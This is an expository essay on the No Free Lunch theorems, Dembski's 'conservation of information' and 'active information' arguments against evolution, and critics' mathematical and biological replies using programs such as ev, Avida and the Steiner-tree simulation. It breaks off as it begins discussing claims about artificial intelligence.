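Wolpert returned to the theorems in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He says that nobody should read them as recommending a uniform distribution over problems, which he and Macready used as a tool for proving other things. He puts more weight on a formula that works for any distribution. If P(f) is the probability of facing the problem f, the chance that algorithm a succeeds is

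P(success | a) = Σ_f P(f) × P(success | f, a)

In each term, one factor describes the world and the other describes the algorithm. An algorithm performs well when it succeeds on the probable functions, and Wolpert calls such an algorithm "aligned" with the distribution.

The toy case illustrates this alignment. A single look at C succeeds on four of the eight functions, and so does a single look at A. If only the four non-decreasing functions occur, each with probability ¼, a look at C succeeds on three of them, with total probability ¾, while a look at A succeeds on only one, with probability ¼.

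Wolpert also warns that showing the real distribution is not uniform doesn't by itself favour any algorithm, because all algorithms again perform equally when averaged over all possible distributions. Critics who reply to Dembski only that the real world has structure have therefore given an incomplete answer. Häggström gives a better one by naming a particular structure, clustering, which local search exploits and which anyone can check for by looking at mutations.

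People who discuss these results often describe an algorithm's match to a problem as information the algorithm has. English did so in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers* (1996), one of the earliest papers on the subject. He called one of his lemmas "Conservation of Information" and argued that whatever an algorithm learns about points it has not yet sampled ultimately comes from prior information. He concluded that no algorithm is best overall, because information about one kind of problem is misinformation about another. This sounds a lot like Dembski's argument, but English wrote as early as 1996 that his results justified no conclusions about natural evolution.

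English later withdrew this reading, in a preface titled "Sampling Bias Is Not Information". He stands by the formal results but says that he had mistaken a bias in how an algorithm picks points for information about the function. Something can only have information about a problem if it has received a signal from it, and he now calls the idea that an algorithm comes with such information "incoherent". In the toy case, a program that always looks at C first does well on non-decreasing functions, but it makes the same choice whichever function comes up, so the mutual information between the choice and the function is 0 bits. The programmer may have had information, if she picked C because she knew that the scores would rise, but the program would do equally well if she had picked C by accident.

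English's correction weakens premise 5 but doesn't refute every version of it. When a search succeeds because it suits its problem, the success alone doesn't show that anyone put information about the problem into the search. One can still ask why the search suits the problem, and in biology the answer would have to come from what is known about organisms and their environments.

### What the theorems do establish

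According to the theorems, a programmer who has no idea what kind of problem is coming has no formal reason to prefer hill climbing to random search, or even to hill descending. Good results on a few test problems don't change this unless she also assumes that future problems will resemble them. Wolpert and Macready add that even if a problem has structure, the programmer must know what the structure is and choose an algorithm that uses it.

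Wolpert extends this to scientific method. Researchers often choose between predictive models by cross-validation, testing each model on data it was not fitted to and keeping the best. Related theorems for machine learning imply that keeping the *worst* would do equally well on a uniform average over all possible worlds. Choosing the best therefore relies on an assumption about the actual world, and Wolpert says that nobody has stated that assumption precisely. He traces the problem to David Hume, who asked what could justify expecting the future to resemble the past.

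Algorithms with equal average performance can also differ in other ways. One might beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by only a little on many others. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid disasters would then have a good reason to choose the first.

The No Free Lunch theorems do not limit what natural selection can do. Whether bacteria evolve an enzyme for digesting nylon depends on the fitness function they actually face, which the theorems do not specify. The bacteria have not chosen mutation and selection from a list of methods, and they don't need a guarantee that the process will work.

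## Active information and the search for a search

The No Free Lunch theorems don't establish that a successful search owes its success to some earlier source, so Dembski still had to show this. In March 2005 he emailed several critics a paper containing what he called a "displacement theorem". According to The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski "Displaces Darwinism" mathematically* (2005), he said it filled in the details of the chapter that Wolpert had described as written in jello. He developed the idea with Robert Marks and later with Winston Ewert. They measure how much better a given search does than blind search, then argue that finding a search that good is at least as hard as finding the target blindly.

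### Endogenous, exogenous and active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, start with two probabilities. Blind search finds the target with probability p, and the search under study finds it with probability q. They define three quantities:

- **Endogenous information**, −log₂ p, is the difficulty of the problem for blind search.
- **Exogenous information**, −log₂ q, is the difficulty that remains for the search under study.
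- **Active information**, log₂(q/p), is the endogenous information minus the exogenous information.

Their example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. A thief who has time to try eight of the 100,000 combinations succeeds with probability 0.00008, so the endogenous information is 13.6 bits. If she learns that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain. Her chance rises to 0.00256, which leaves 8.6 bits of exogenous information. The tip provides 5 bits of active information, one per digit, because it rules out half the options on each wheel. If the tip is false and the digits are all odd, she can't open the lock by following it, and the active information is negative.

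Dawkins's weasel phrase has 28 characters, each with 27 possible symbols, so its endogenous information, the surprisal of a correct guess, is about 133 bits. Dawkins's program almost always reaches the phrase, so q is close to 1, the exogenous information is close to zero and the active information is close to 133 bits.

Dembski and Marks analyse a simplified version that freezes each correct letter and redraws only the wrong ones. (In Dawkins's program, as described earlier, a copy can lose a correct letter, though the program seldom keeps that copy.) The simplified version finds a given letter within Q rounds with probability 1 − (26/27)^Q, so it finds all 28 with probability

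q = (1 − (26/27)^Q)²⁸

After 100 rounds, q is about 0.52, and the exogenous information is 0.9 bits. With 100 blind guesses at the complete phrase, it would be 126.5 bits, so the active information is about 125.6 bits. They also analyse a search closer to natural selection, which flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change only if the score improves. This search needs only about 715 flips on average to find a particular string of 131 bits, even if every bit is wrong at the start. Blind guessing would need more than 10³⁹ attempts.

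These searches do well because they receive partial credit. Dembski and Marks compare this to the children's game of calling out "warmer" or "colder". Dawkins typed the target phrase into the weasel program's scoring rule, so nobody disputes that the program contained the answer from the start. Dawkins warned that the program is misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant goal.

However, active information only compares two probabilities, and a high value doesn't show that anybody supplied knowledge. Dembski and Marks calculate that Q blind guesses have about log₂ Q bits of active information relative to a single guess. A guesser who tries 1,024 times therefore gets about 10 bits without knowing anything about the target. English's point that a bias in sampling is not information also applies here. A program that always opens the first of eight boxes has 3 bits of active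 information if the prize is in that box.

Dembski and Marks nonetheless use "active information" to mean both the number log₂(q/p) and the specific knowledge about the target that went into the search, and they call these two senses equivalent. The lucky program shows that the senses differ. Their conclusion that evolutionary algorithms do not create "novel information" depends on the second sense. They give sounder practical advice when they ask people who publish simulations of evolution to report how hard the problem is for blind search and how much help the program gets.

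### Why good searches are rare

In *The Conservation of Information*, a 2006 draft, Dembski argued that successful searches "do not magically materialize" and must themselves be found by searching. In *A General Theory of Information Cost Incurred by Successful Search*, Dembski, Ewert and Marks answered the question of how hard it is to find a good search. Their paper defines a search by six components. In a comment quoted in *Dembski's, Ewert's and Marks's Concept of a Search Applied to Exhaustive Searches* (2013), Ewert explains that picking a search at random means picking all six at random.

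The theorem defines a search by how often it returns each candidate, regardless of how it works. Two searches that both return one candidate 60% of the time and another 40% of the time count as the same search. A search is therefore a list of probabilities, one for each candidate, that add up to 1. With three candidates, the list might be 0.23, 0.68 and 0.09. Dembski and his co-authors take all lists to be equally likely as a natural starting point. This favours no candidate, so each has the same probability when averaged over all lists. A target that makes up a fraction p of the candidates therefore has an average probability p of being found, the same as under blind search.

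The main result takes one more step. Let F be the fraction of searches that succeed with probability q or more. Even if all the others always fail, the average success rate is at least F × q. That average is p, so

F × q ≤ p, and therefore F ≤ p/q

This is a case of Markov's inequality, which applies to any quantity that can't be negative. If the average bank balance in a town is $1,000 and nobody is overdrawn, at most one resident in 100 can have $100,000 or more.

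For example, a field one kilometre square contains a million one-metre squares, one of which is the target. A blind draw hits the target with probability one in a million. If an apple tree in the field drops half its apples into that square, q is ½.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous information | log₂ 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| Exogenous information | log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| Active information | log₂ 500,000 | 18.9 bits |
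| Largest possible fraction of searches this good | 0.000001 ÷ 0.5 | 2 in a million |
| Smallest cost of picking one at random | −log₂ 0.000002 | 18.9 bits |

Picking a good search takes at least as many bits as the search's active information. Adding the 1 bit still needed to hit the target gives 19.9 bits, the same as a blind draw needs. This is why the result is called "conservation of information". Picking a search at random and then using it succeeds no more often than a blind guess.

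If all lists of probabilities over the million squares are equally likely, the exact fraction that gives the target at least a half is (½)^999,999, or about one in 10^301,030. This is far below the bound because a typical list spreads its probability thinly over the whole field.

George Montañez, a computer scientist who has written critical versions of evolution programs with Ewert, later proved related theorems. In *The Famine of Forte* (2017), he holds the search method fixed and varies the problem. In a suitably symmetric collection of problems, the fraction on which the method does well has the same p/q limit. He also bounds a search's expected success by the mutual information between the target and whatever the search can observe. If every target is equally likely and the observations are unrelated to the target, no search beats blind guessing. That result seems more useful than the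 p/q bound for understanding evolution, because it depends on whether a search receives feedback about its target. Organisms do get feedback, since some die and others reproduce.

### Does nature draw its searches at random?

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't imply that the tree in the field is a miracle. Apples fall near trees because of gravity. The tree stands where it does because a seed landed there, and no one and nothing chose among all conceivable distributions of apples. The seed's position also needs an explanation, as Dembski could reply, but that explanation would involve birds, wind and soil, and we can't work out from the p/q bound how probable they made this spot.

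The argument applies to evolution only if nature drew its "search" from a collection whose average success is p. Dembski and Marks defend equal probabilities by citing Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which says that someone with no prior knowledge should treat all possibilities as equally likely. But we know a good deal about organisms. The principle also gives different answers depending on which collection we apply it to. If the collection contained only populations whose fitter members leave more offspring, the average would no longer be p.

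Felsenstein and English accepted the theorem in *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015) and examined which searches the collection contains. Felsenstein admitted that he had earlier misread the argument as a choice among all possible fitness surfaces (fitness functions pictured as landscapes, with fitter genotypes higher up). The collection actually includes searches that move downhill, move sideways or ignore fitness altogether, and most of its searches can't result from going uphill on any surface.

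To show how unusual evolution is in such a collection, they imagine a "bug" with a single DNA sequence of 1,000 bases. Each base could change to any of three others, so the sequence has 3,000 neighbours. In each generation, the bug moves to its fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter than its current sequence. The target is the single fittest sequence. If the bug starts at a random sequence and takes one step, it ends at the target if it started there or at any of the target's 3,000 neighbours. Its chance of success is therefore 3,001 times p, whatever the fitness surface looks like.

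This shows that the average search in the collection is a bad model of anything that responds to fitness. But the result is weaker than it might seem, because there are about 10⁶⁰² sequences of that length, so 3,001 times p is still practically zero. As the No Free Lunch theorems imply, making 3,001 different blind guesses and keeping the fittest would give exactly the same chance. In Dembski and Marks's terms, the bug has gained 11.6 bits out of 2,000.

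English also simulated the bug on a "white noise" surface, where every sequence gets its fitness at random. The bug climbed until no neighbour was fitter, and typically ended at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences. That would be enough if one sequence in a thousand were viable, but nearly useless if only one in 10⁶⁰ were.

Smoothness makes a much larger difference. In the most favourable case, the bug can reach the target in 49 steps from any sequence that differs from the target at no more than 49 places. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ of these, a tiny part of the space. But if each base contributes to fitness independently of the others, each step corrects one wrong base, and the bug reaches the target from any sequence in at most 1,000 steps. Its success is then certain, and its active information is the full 2,000 bits. Most of the active information in this example therefore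 comes from the shape of the surface, and only a little comes from the bug's preference for fitter neighbours.

### Why fitness surfaces are smooth

Felsenstein and English attribute smoothness to physics. Forces weaken with distance, and events far apart in a body, or at different times in its development, mostly don't affect each other. *Conservation of arguments* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025) gives the example of genes that affect earwax, which generally have little influence on how the kidneys develop. Real mutations sometimes interact, but on a white-noise surface every gene would interact strongly with every other. Two mutations that were each harmless could be disastrous together, and their joint effect could not be predicted from their separate effects.

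The same article also mentions a biological source of smoothness. In computer simulations by Lee Altenberg, Günter Wagner and others, populations evolved towards regions of the surface where further improvement was easier. The surface a lineage faces today may therefore be partly a product of its own past evolution.

Real surfaces may be less smooth than the additive example, but evolution doesn't have to find the single fittest genotype. Felsenstein and English point out that a species survives or dies out depending on its fitness along the way, and we are almost certainly not the fittest organism possible.

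Ewert replied on Evolution News & Views that the two critics had not disputed any theorem. He also argued that selection, replication and mutation are not enough, because one must also "assume a suitable fitness landscape". That, he argued, requires something beyond Darwinism, such as "laws or self-organization". For example, he wrote that a process biased towards producing birds is at least as improbable as the birds, so evolution only moves the improbability from the bird to the process.

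Felsenstein replied on The Panda's Thumb in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them*. He agreed with the theorems and said that he and English had objected only to what Dembski, Ewert and Marks infer from them. He argued that the "laws" Ewert asks for can be the laws of physics, and that the "self-organization" can be reproduction, which all organisms do. He thought it was reasonable to read the theorems as a case for design. Dembski had said in an interview that the work was the most powerful theoretical challenge to Darwinian evolution to date, and Marks had written that it points to an intelligent designer as the ultimate source.

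Ewert is right that natural selection needs a suitable fitness surface, and biologists have no reason to deny it. His claim that the bird-making process is as improbable as the bird is harder to accept, because it concerns processes drawn at random from the collection and needs the same premise that failed for the apple tree. If ordinary physics makes fitness surfaces smooth, one could still ask why physics is that way. Felsenstein and English reply that this question is for cosmologists, since biologists study how organisms behave under existing physical laws. The p/q bound doesn't help answer it, because nobody knows what probability distribution, if any, the laws of physics were drawn from.

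### The Steiner-tree program

Dave Thomas, a physicist and mathematician, wanted an evolutionary program that nobody could dismiss as another weasel program. In The Panda's Thumb (2006), he explains that he wrote one for a talk replying to the intelligent-design advocate Phillip Johnson, and that it needs no details of the target solution. He chose Steiner's problem, which is to find the shortest network of roads connecting a set of points.

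The problem is hard because adding junctions can shorten the network. Four towns at the corners of a square with 100 km sides can be connected by 300 km of road along three sides, or by 283 km along two diagonals that cross in the middle. The shortest network has two junctions inside the square and is about 273 km long. Thomas's program evolves candidate networks and favours the shorter ones, without needing to be given the positions of the junctions.

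According to *Memo to physicist David Thomas*, a post on the intelligent-design blog Uncommon Descent, Thomas challenged anyone who thought the answer was hidden in the fitness test to identify the "precise code snippet". He also held a public design contest in the summer of 2006. By his account in The Panda's Thumb (2016), programmers from Uncommon Descent could not produce a better design than the program had. Roy, a forum contributor, later asked in *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2* how a programmer could smuggle in an answer he doesn't know, and why such programs don't always give the same answer.

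Ewert, Dembski and Marks responded with a 2012 paper about the program. Its abstract, reprinted in *Subindo a Árvore de Steiner* (2012), attributes the success of such algorithms to "the programmer's prior knowledge". Thomas complained in 2016 that a later article by Ewert had replaced Steiner's problem with a much simpler one, minimum spanning trees, which allows no new junctions. In the four-town example, the minimum spanning tree is the 300 km network, so someone who studied only that problem would miss what the program had found.

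The two sides mean different things by "built in". Thomas's critics did find places where he had adjusted the code to make it work better, as another contributor to Roy's thread grants. But the adjustments are the same for every set of points, while the best network is different for each set. The program contains general help, such as the rule that shorter is better, but not the answer to any particular problem. Dembski and his colleagues can call this help active information, because by their definition any program that beats blind search has some, but it doesn't follow that the program merely returned what its author put in.

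General help doesn't require a programmer either. Thomas wanted a problem with a physical counterpart, and Steiner's problem has a well-known one. If you dip two parallel plates joined by pins into soapy water, the film between them settles into a network connecting the pins, with junctions in the right sort of places. It may not be the shortest possible, but it is far shorter than a random network. The soap film therefore has considerable active information, all of it from surface tension.

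### The 2025 monograph and the charge of displacement

Dembski's fullest statement of the argument so far is a 58-page monograph on the law of conservation of information, published in 2025 in BIO-Complexity, the Discovery Institute's house journal. He had posted parts of it that January, and *There is still no free lunch re* (2025) reproduces the section on what he calls the "displacement fallacy". He argues that people commit this fallacy when they explain one improbable thing by another that they leave unexplained, like a shell game operator moving the pea from cup to cup.

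One of Dembski's examples is a 2001 television interview in which the anthropologist Eugenie Scott compared natural selection to a technician who stands behind a typing monkey and whites out its mistakes. Dembski asked how the technician knows enough Shakespeare to spot a mistake. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but a weaker one to natural selection, which has no text to check against. A bacterium with a broken enzyme fails because it can't digest its food, and nobody has to know what the correct gene looks like.

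Dembski makes the same charge against Dawkins's *Climbing Mount Improbable*, in which evolution reaches great heights by small steps up a gentle slope. He says the mountain may be sheer on every side, and that even if it has a gradual path, a mountain with such a path "may itself be improbable". The Panda's Thumb replied in 2025 that this holds only if all surfaces are equally probable, an assumption Häggström had already rejected. Whether a particular adaptation could have evolved by small steps is a good question, but biologists have to answer it by studying that adaptation.

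Dembski also extends the charge to simulations, including Avida (a digital world of self-copying programs), Thomas's program and the ev program. He writes that he and his colleagues once had to work out case by case where the information had entered, but that this is no longer so important because the theory guarantees that somebody smuggled it in. He compares this to the pigeonhole principle, which says that if 101 letters go into 100 mailboxes, some mailbox must get at least two. The comparison fails because the pigeonhole principle is true however the letters got there, whereas the p/q bound is about a search drawn from a particular collection, and nobody draws a simulation that way. The theory guarantees only that a successful simulation has a success rate above p, which anyone could see by running it.

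Critics also found smaller problems. Dembski uses chains of English words as a model of evolution, and reports that a computer search of a standard word list found no path from the word A to TOFU, OBEY, IDOL, HYMN or ENVY. A contributor to Roy's thread quickly found one for TOFU: A, O, OF, OFF, TOFF, TOFU. He found others for OBEY, IDOL and HYMN, and reached ENVY by also allowing two words to join. He used words that may not be on Dembski's list, so this doesn't show that the computer search was wrong, but it shows that whether a target can be reached depends on the dictionary and on which changes are allowed. For proteins, too, one has to find out which sequences work and which mutations connect them.

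Another contributor, who had made the smoothness argument at The Panda's Thumb ten years earlier, said the monograph attacked a straw man. The critics claim only that many fitness surfaces are much smoother than white noise. Dembski apparently takes them to mean that *all* fitness surfaces are smooth, and answers by listing physical processes that are not, but a few rough examples don't refute the critics' claim.

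If every good search needs a better search to find it, the regress has to stop somewhere. In the 2026 ID the Future podcast episode *Irreducible Intelligence*, Dembski gives three possible endpoints: information loaded into the universe at the beginning, brute chance, or what he calls "irreducible intelligence". His theorem doesn't favour the last of these. By his own broad definition, an engineer who reliably picks good designs is a search as much as a population of bacteria is. The engineer therefore has active information too, and by the same argument that information would need a source. Dembski may have philosophical reasons for exempting intelligence, but he would have to defend them separately. One contributor to Roy's thread suggested that the argument is closer to fine-tuning, the idea that somebody set up the laws of nature to allow life, than to an objection to evolution. Read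 that way, it is compatible with every organism having evolved by natural selection.

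## How natural selection moves information from the environment into genomes

A cactus suggests that the area is dry, and a dry area probably has plants that store water. Peck and Waxman (2025) use this example in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* to explain how selection creates information. Random genomes are unrelated to their environment. But organisms suited to their environment leave more offspring, so after many generations the surviving genomes depend on what that environment was like. The genomes and the environment then have mutual information, which they lacked at the start.

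The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent natural selection from moving information into genomes, because each round of births and deaths is a new observation of the environment. Mutation on its own would be like guessing in the eight-box game without looking, but selection is like opening another box in every generation.

### A genome with 100 sites

Suppose that 100 independent sites in a genome each have two variants that start out equally common, and that the environment favours one variant at each site. A random individual has all 100 favoured variants with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. If selection raises the frequency of each favoured variant from 0.5 to 0.99, that probability becomes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The surprisal of the all-favoured genome falls from 100 bits to about 1.45 bits, an information gain of roughly 98.5 bits.

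A population of a million would almost certainly contain no such genome at the start, but by the end more than a third of its members have one. Sexual reproduction makes this possible by shuffling the sites, which brings favoured variants from different ancestors together in one individual.

The 98.5 bits measure progress towards one fixed pattern. Mutual information also requires an environment that can vary. Suppose that each site corresponds to a feature of the environment, such as damp or dry soil, which is equally likely to favour either variant. Before selection, the variant at a site gives no information about that feature. Afterwards it matches the feature 99% of the time, so reading the genome reduces uncertainty about each feature from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.92 bits per site, or about 92 bits in total. In engineering terms, selection here is a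 noisy channel that transmits 100 binary digits with a 1% error rate.

### How fast selection can work

Selection works by letting some candidates reproduce and not others. Suppose a fraction s of the candidates survives. A genome that made up a fraction x of the candidates can make up at most x/s of the survivors, and it reaches that limit only if every copy of it survives. Its probability therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/s, so selection supplies at most

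−log₂ s bits

in that generation. If half the candidates survive, the limit is 1 bit. If one in a thousand survives, it is about 10 bits.

If each favoured variant in the 100-site example increases reproduction by 1%, a genome with all the favoured variants initially reproduces 1.64 times as well as the average. Selection therefore adds 0.72 bits in the first generation and less in later ones, and the whole change takes about 460 generations.

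The limit applies only to the sorting, and sexual reproduction can add a lot of information afterwards. Suppose the half of the population with more favoured variants breeds, so that selection can supply at most 1 bit. This raises the average number of favoured variants from 50 to about 54. Once reproduction has shuffled the sites, the probability of a genome with all 100 favoured variants rises from 0.5¹⁰⁰ to 0.54¹⁰⁰, a gain of 11 bits. The gain can exceed 1 bit because selection acts separately on every member of the population, and shuffling combines the results.

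The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early estimate of how much information selection has supplied in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured genetic information as the surprisal of its arising by chance, and showed that it accumulates in proportion to the "substitutional load", the fitness a population loses while a better variant is replacing a worse one. The load he assumed gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals had gained around 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, which is less than 2% of the 6 × 10⁹ bits that a human genome could hold.

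Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, showed that selection can work much faster than this. They define information by comparing the probability of each outcome u with selection, ψ(u), to its probability without selection, φ(u):

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u))

D is high if selection makes an unlikely outcome likely, so that a second population evolving under the same conditions would end up in much the same state. They proved that the gain in D for the whole population obeys

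gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies within the population. It can't exceed log₂(1/(1 − L)), where L is the gap between the highest and average fitness, as a fraction of the highest. If every copy of the fittest genome survives, 1 − L equals s, so the maximum value of C is the earlier limit of −log₂ s. The new bound is therefore about N times higher than the older ones.

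The population can get close to N bits per unit of C only if selection at each site is weak. Suppose a mutation appears in one member of a population of 100. Without selection, it has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everybody. If only its carrier can reproduce, the mutation takes over in one generation, which gives 6.6 bits, but C is also 6.6 bits. Weak selection changes the final odds only slightly, but almost none of its C goes into making the mutation spread unusually fast.

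With modest variation in fitness, the bound would allow a population of 10,000 to gain 6 × 10⁸ bits in a million generations, about a tenth of what the human genome could hold. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, since some selection was probably strong, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. The figure is an upper limit, so it doesn't show how much any lineage gained, but it makes it hard to argue that selection is too slow in principle.

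Mutation also keeps erasing the information selection has gained. Hledík and colleagues found no general bound on how much information a population can maintain, but weak selection was again the most efficient. They simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, where each favoured variant raised fitness by 1%. At any one site, the favoured variant was present only about two thirds of the time, which amounts to 0.088 bits. The population maintained 88 bits across all the sites, and C averaged 0.0012 bits per generation. Without recombination, mutation limits how much information a population can maintain, however strong selection is, according to a result by Chris Watkins that they cite.

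### Schneider's binding sites

A binding site is a short stretch of DNA that a particular protein attaches to, often to switch a gene on or off. In 2000, the molecular biologist Thomas Schneider published ev, a program he wrote to test whether such sites evolve to contain as much information as the protein needs to find them. A protein that has to find 16 sites among 256 positions needs log₂(256/16) = 4 bits per site.

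Each of the program's 64 organisms starts with a random genome of 256 bases. Part of the genome encodes the protein, as a table of 24 numbers and a threshold. The protein attaches wherever the numbers for six consecutive bases add up to more than the threshold. The program picks the positions of the 16 sites and keeps them fixed. In each generation it counts the sites each organism's protein misses and the wrong places where it attaches. Copies of the half with fewer mistakes replace the other half, and every organism gets one random mutation.

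Schneider measured the information in the sites by how much their bases agree. A position contributes 2 bits if all 16 sites have the same base there, and none if the four bases are equally common. The information started near zero. In the run he described, an organism that made no mistakes appeared after 704 generations, and the information then fluctuated around 4 bits per site. The probability of 16 such sites arising by chance is about 2⁻⁶⁴. When he turned selection off, the information decayed back to zero, halving about every 61 generations.

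Montañez, Ewert and colleagues (2010), in *A Vivisection of the ev Computer Organism*, agreed that the program works but credited its success to five sources of active information: the structure of the simulated protein, the mistake count, the large number of attempts, the rule that keeps good mutations and discards bad ones, and a suitable mutation rate. Most of this list describes natural selection, since the mistake count is the fitness function and the rule for keeping good mutations is selection itself.

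Their point about the protein's structure is more interesting. In about 0.15% of random genomes the protein attaches nowhere, whereas 256 coin flips would almost never all come up tails. The structure therefore favours genomes with few binding sites, like the target. When they gave each position in the second half of the genome an even chance of being a site, the success rate within 100,000 attempts fell from 91% to 5%. So the program has a head start, although real genomes also have few sites for any one protein. By their own estimate, up to 90 bits of difficulty remained after the head start, and selection had to supply those bits.

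They also found that a simpler method, which changes one genome at a time and keeps any change that doesn't make it worse, is more efficient than Schneider's. They say it is about 700 times as efficient, but their own counts, 10,601 attempts against 63,568, make it six times as efficient. Neither figure affects whether the information in the binding sites increased.

Schneider replied that he had never claimed the search was unguided, since the program includes selection. He also said that his critics had analysed the wrong quantity, the information needed to find the sites, which is fixed from the start by the genome's size and the number of sites. He said they had ignored the information in the sites themselves, which starts at zero and rises. Marks agreed in a 2011 reply that the genome gains information by extracting it from the environment, and Schneider took this as settling the matter.

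The simulation has weaknesses that its intelligent-design critics didn't raise. Its protein either attaches to a site or doesn't, while real proteins attach to some sites more strongly than others. According to *A reexamination of information theory-based methods for DNA-binding site identification*, this makes it doubtful that the information in real sites generally matches the amount needed to find them. Schneider also overstated the result when he wrote that ev completely answers the creationists. Ev shows that mutation and selection can put information into a genome, which a strict conservation law for genomes would forbid, but one small program can't show how smooth the fitness surfaces of real organisms are.

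### Digital organisms in Avida

*Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes the organisms in Avida as self-copying computer programs, each with its own virtual processor and a genome that is a sequence of instructions. The instructions include the code for making a copy, and copying introduces random errors. Most errors that matter slow or stop an organism's copying, but a few speed it up, and those variants spread.

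In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study whether a complex ability can evolve from simpler ones. They gave the organisms 26 instructions, only one of which, nand, was a logic operation. An organism that combined nands into any of nine logic functions got extra processing time, and harder functions earned more. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree, which takes at least five nands. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved.

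Ewert, Dembski and Marks reanalysed Avida in 2009 and called its rewards for simpler functions "stair step active information". They reported that Avida does worse without these rewards, which Lenski and colleagues had already shown with their second set of populations. They also found a simpler search that reaches the target in fewer instructions, and did the same for ev a year later. Ewert published another critique in 2014. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), a reply on The Panda's Thumb, argued that the research shows Darwinian processes can produce "irreducible complexity", the intelligent-design term for a system that stops working if it loses any one part. That seems right, since nobody designed the programs that perform EQU. But the experimenters chose which simpler functions to reward, so the result doesn't show that any particular feature of living things had useful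 intermediate stages.

In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford objected that earlier Avida studies had used mutations with extremely large effects on fitness. When they reduced the effects to about 0.075 or less, no new logic operations evolved. Real beneficial mutations often have effects that small, so Avida's default settings are a poor guide to how fast evolution happens. However, the 0.075 cut-off comes from one program with its own population sizes and running times, so we can't apply it to bacteria.

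### Hazen's law of increasing functional information

Christoph Adami, one of Lenski's co-authors, suggested in *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) that biologists might find general principles by studying the evolution of information instead of complexity. In 2023 the mineralogist Robert Hazen, the astrobiologist Michael Wong and several colleagues proposed a law of this kind. It concerns functional information, a measure that the biologist Jack Szostak introduced for comparing molecules such as RNA. A configuration has −log₂ F bits of functional information, where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a given function at least as well as it does.

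According to the proposed law, the functional information of a system increases if many of its configurations undergo selection for some function. Hazen and his colleagues apply this to nonliving things as well as living ones. They count persistence as a function, so a mineral that survives heat and pressure has passed a kind of selection. They point out that the number of different minerals grew from a few dozen in the early solar system to several thousand on Earth.

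Hazen's law doesn't directly contradict Dembski's conservation law, though the two sound like opposites. Hazen's law takes selection as given, and Dembski would ask where the conditions for selection came from. Critics of Hazen's law object that functional information is undefined until someone specifies the function, and that a molecule that is excellent at one task may be useless at another. They add that calculating F exactly would require testing every possible configuration. They also argue that the law is nearly true by definition, because selection for a function means that configurations which perform it well are more likely to remain. Finally, minerals have no offspring that could inherit an improvement, so it isn't clear that the word "selection" should cover both minerals and organisms.

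The first objection is much weaker for organisms, because reproductive success provides the function. In Peck and Waxman's model there are Ω possible types of organism, and Q of them are at least as fit as the observed one. The observed organism's functional information is then log₂(Ω/Q), close to Felsenstein's measure of specified information. A well-adapted organism can be described in fewer bits if the fittest types get the shortest codes than if codes are assigned at random. Peck and Waxman use this reduction as a second measure of information, and they proved that it differs from log₂(Ω/Q) by less than 4 bits. The same is true when we use the organism to shorten the description of its environment, so the organism and its environment give almost equal amounts of information about each other.

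The evidence doesn't support a law that genomic information steadily increases. In the simulation ev, the information disappeared after selection stopped. Parasites lose genes when their hosts provide what they need. The bounds that Hledík and colleagues proved are more useful than such a law because they relate how fast genomes gain information to quantities biologists can try to measure, such as population size and variation in fitness.

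### Where the information was before

Biologists who say that the environment supplied a genome's information concede Ewert's point that selection needs a suitable fitness surface. Peck and Waxman show how little selection achieves on an unsuitable surface, using Kauffman's NK model with the fitness effect of each site depending on every other site. A genome with 5 million sites then stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations. Only about one base in 300,000 has changed, and the rest are as random as at the start. Yet a change at any site would now be harmful, so counting 2 bits for every site that selection protects would credit the genome with 10 million bits.

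Natural selection can add information to genomes without removing any from the environment, so biologists don't have to concede that information is conserved in the way Dembski's comparison with money suggests. Someone who spends a dollar no longer has it, but dry soil is just as dry after a cactus adapts to it. In the 100-site example, the genomes went from 0 to 92 bits of mutual information with their environment, and the environment lost nothing.

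The environment also doesn't have to contain a description of the organism. Schneider's program fixed where the binding sites were, but not which bases they should have, and the pattern kept drifting after the organisms had stopped making mistakes. Any pattern worked as long as the protein recognised it and didn't attach elsewhere. Much of the information in the sites was therefore about another part of the same genome. Schneider doubted that it makes sense to speak of "information" in an environment without an organism to respond to it.

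## The conservation law applied to artificial intelligence

Intelligent-design authors themselves extended the conservation law from evolution to AI. Dembski's 2024 essay *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction* lists three cases in which a creation supposedly surpasses its creator: Satan's rebellion against God, Darwinian evolution, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that would match and then exceed all human cognitive ability. In ID The Future's *Why Intelligence is Necessary to Explain Nature's Functional Information* (2026), he said that conservation of information shows that AI systems can't learn so much from themselves that they become superintelligent. He named as forerunners Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had no pretensions to originate anything, and the physicist Léon Brillouin, who wrote in 1962 that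 computing machines transform known information without creating any. In *Non-Computable You* (2022), Dembski's collaborator Marks also claims that people do things AI never will.

### Holloway's argument from Levin's law

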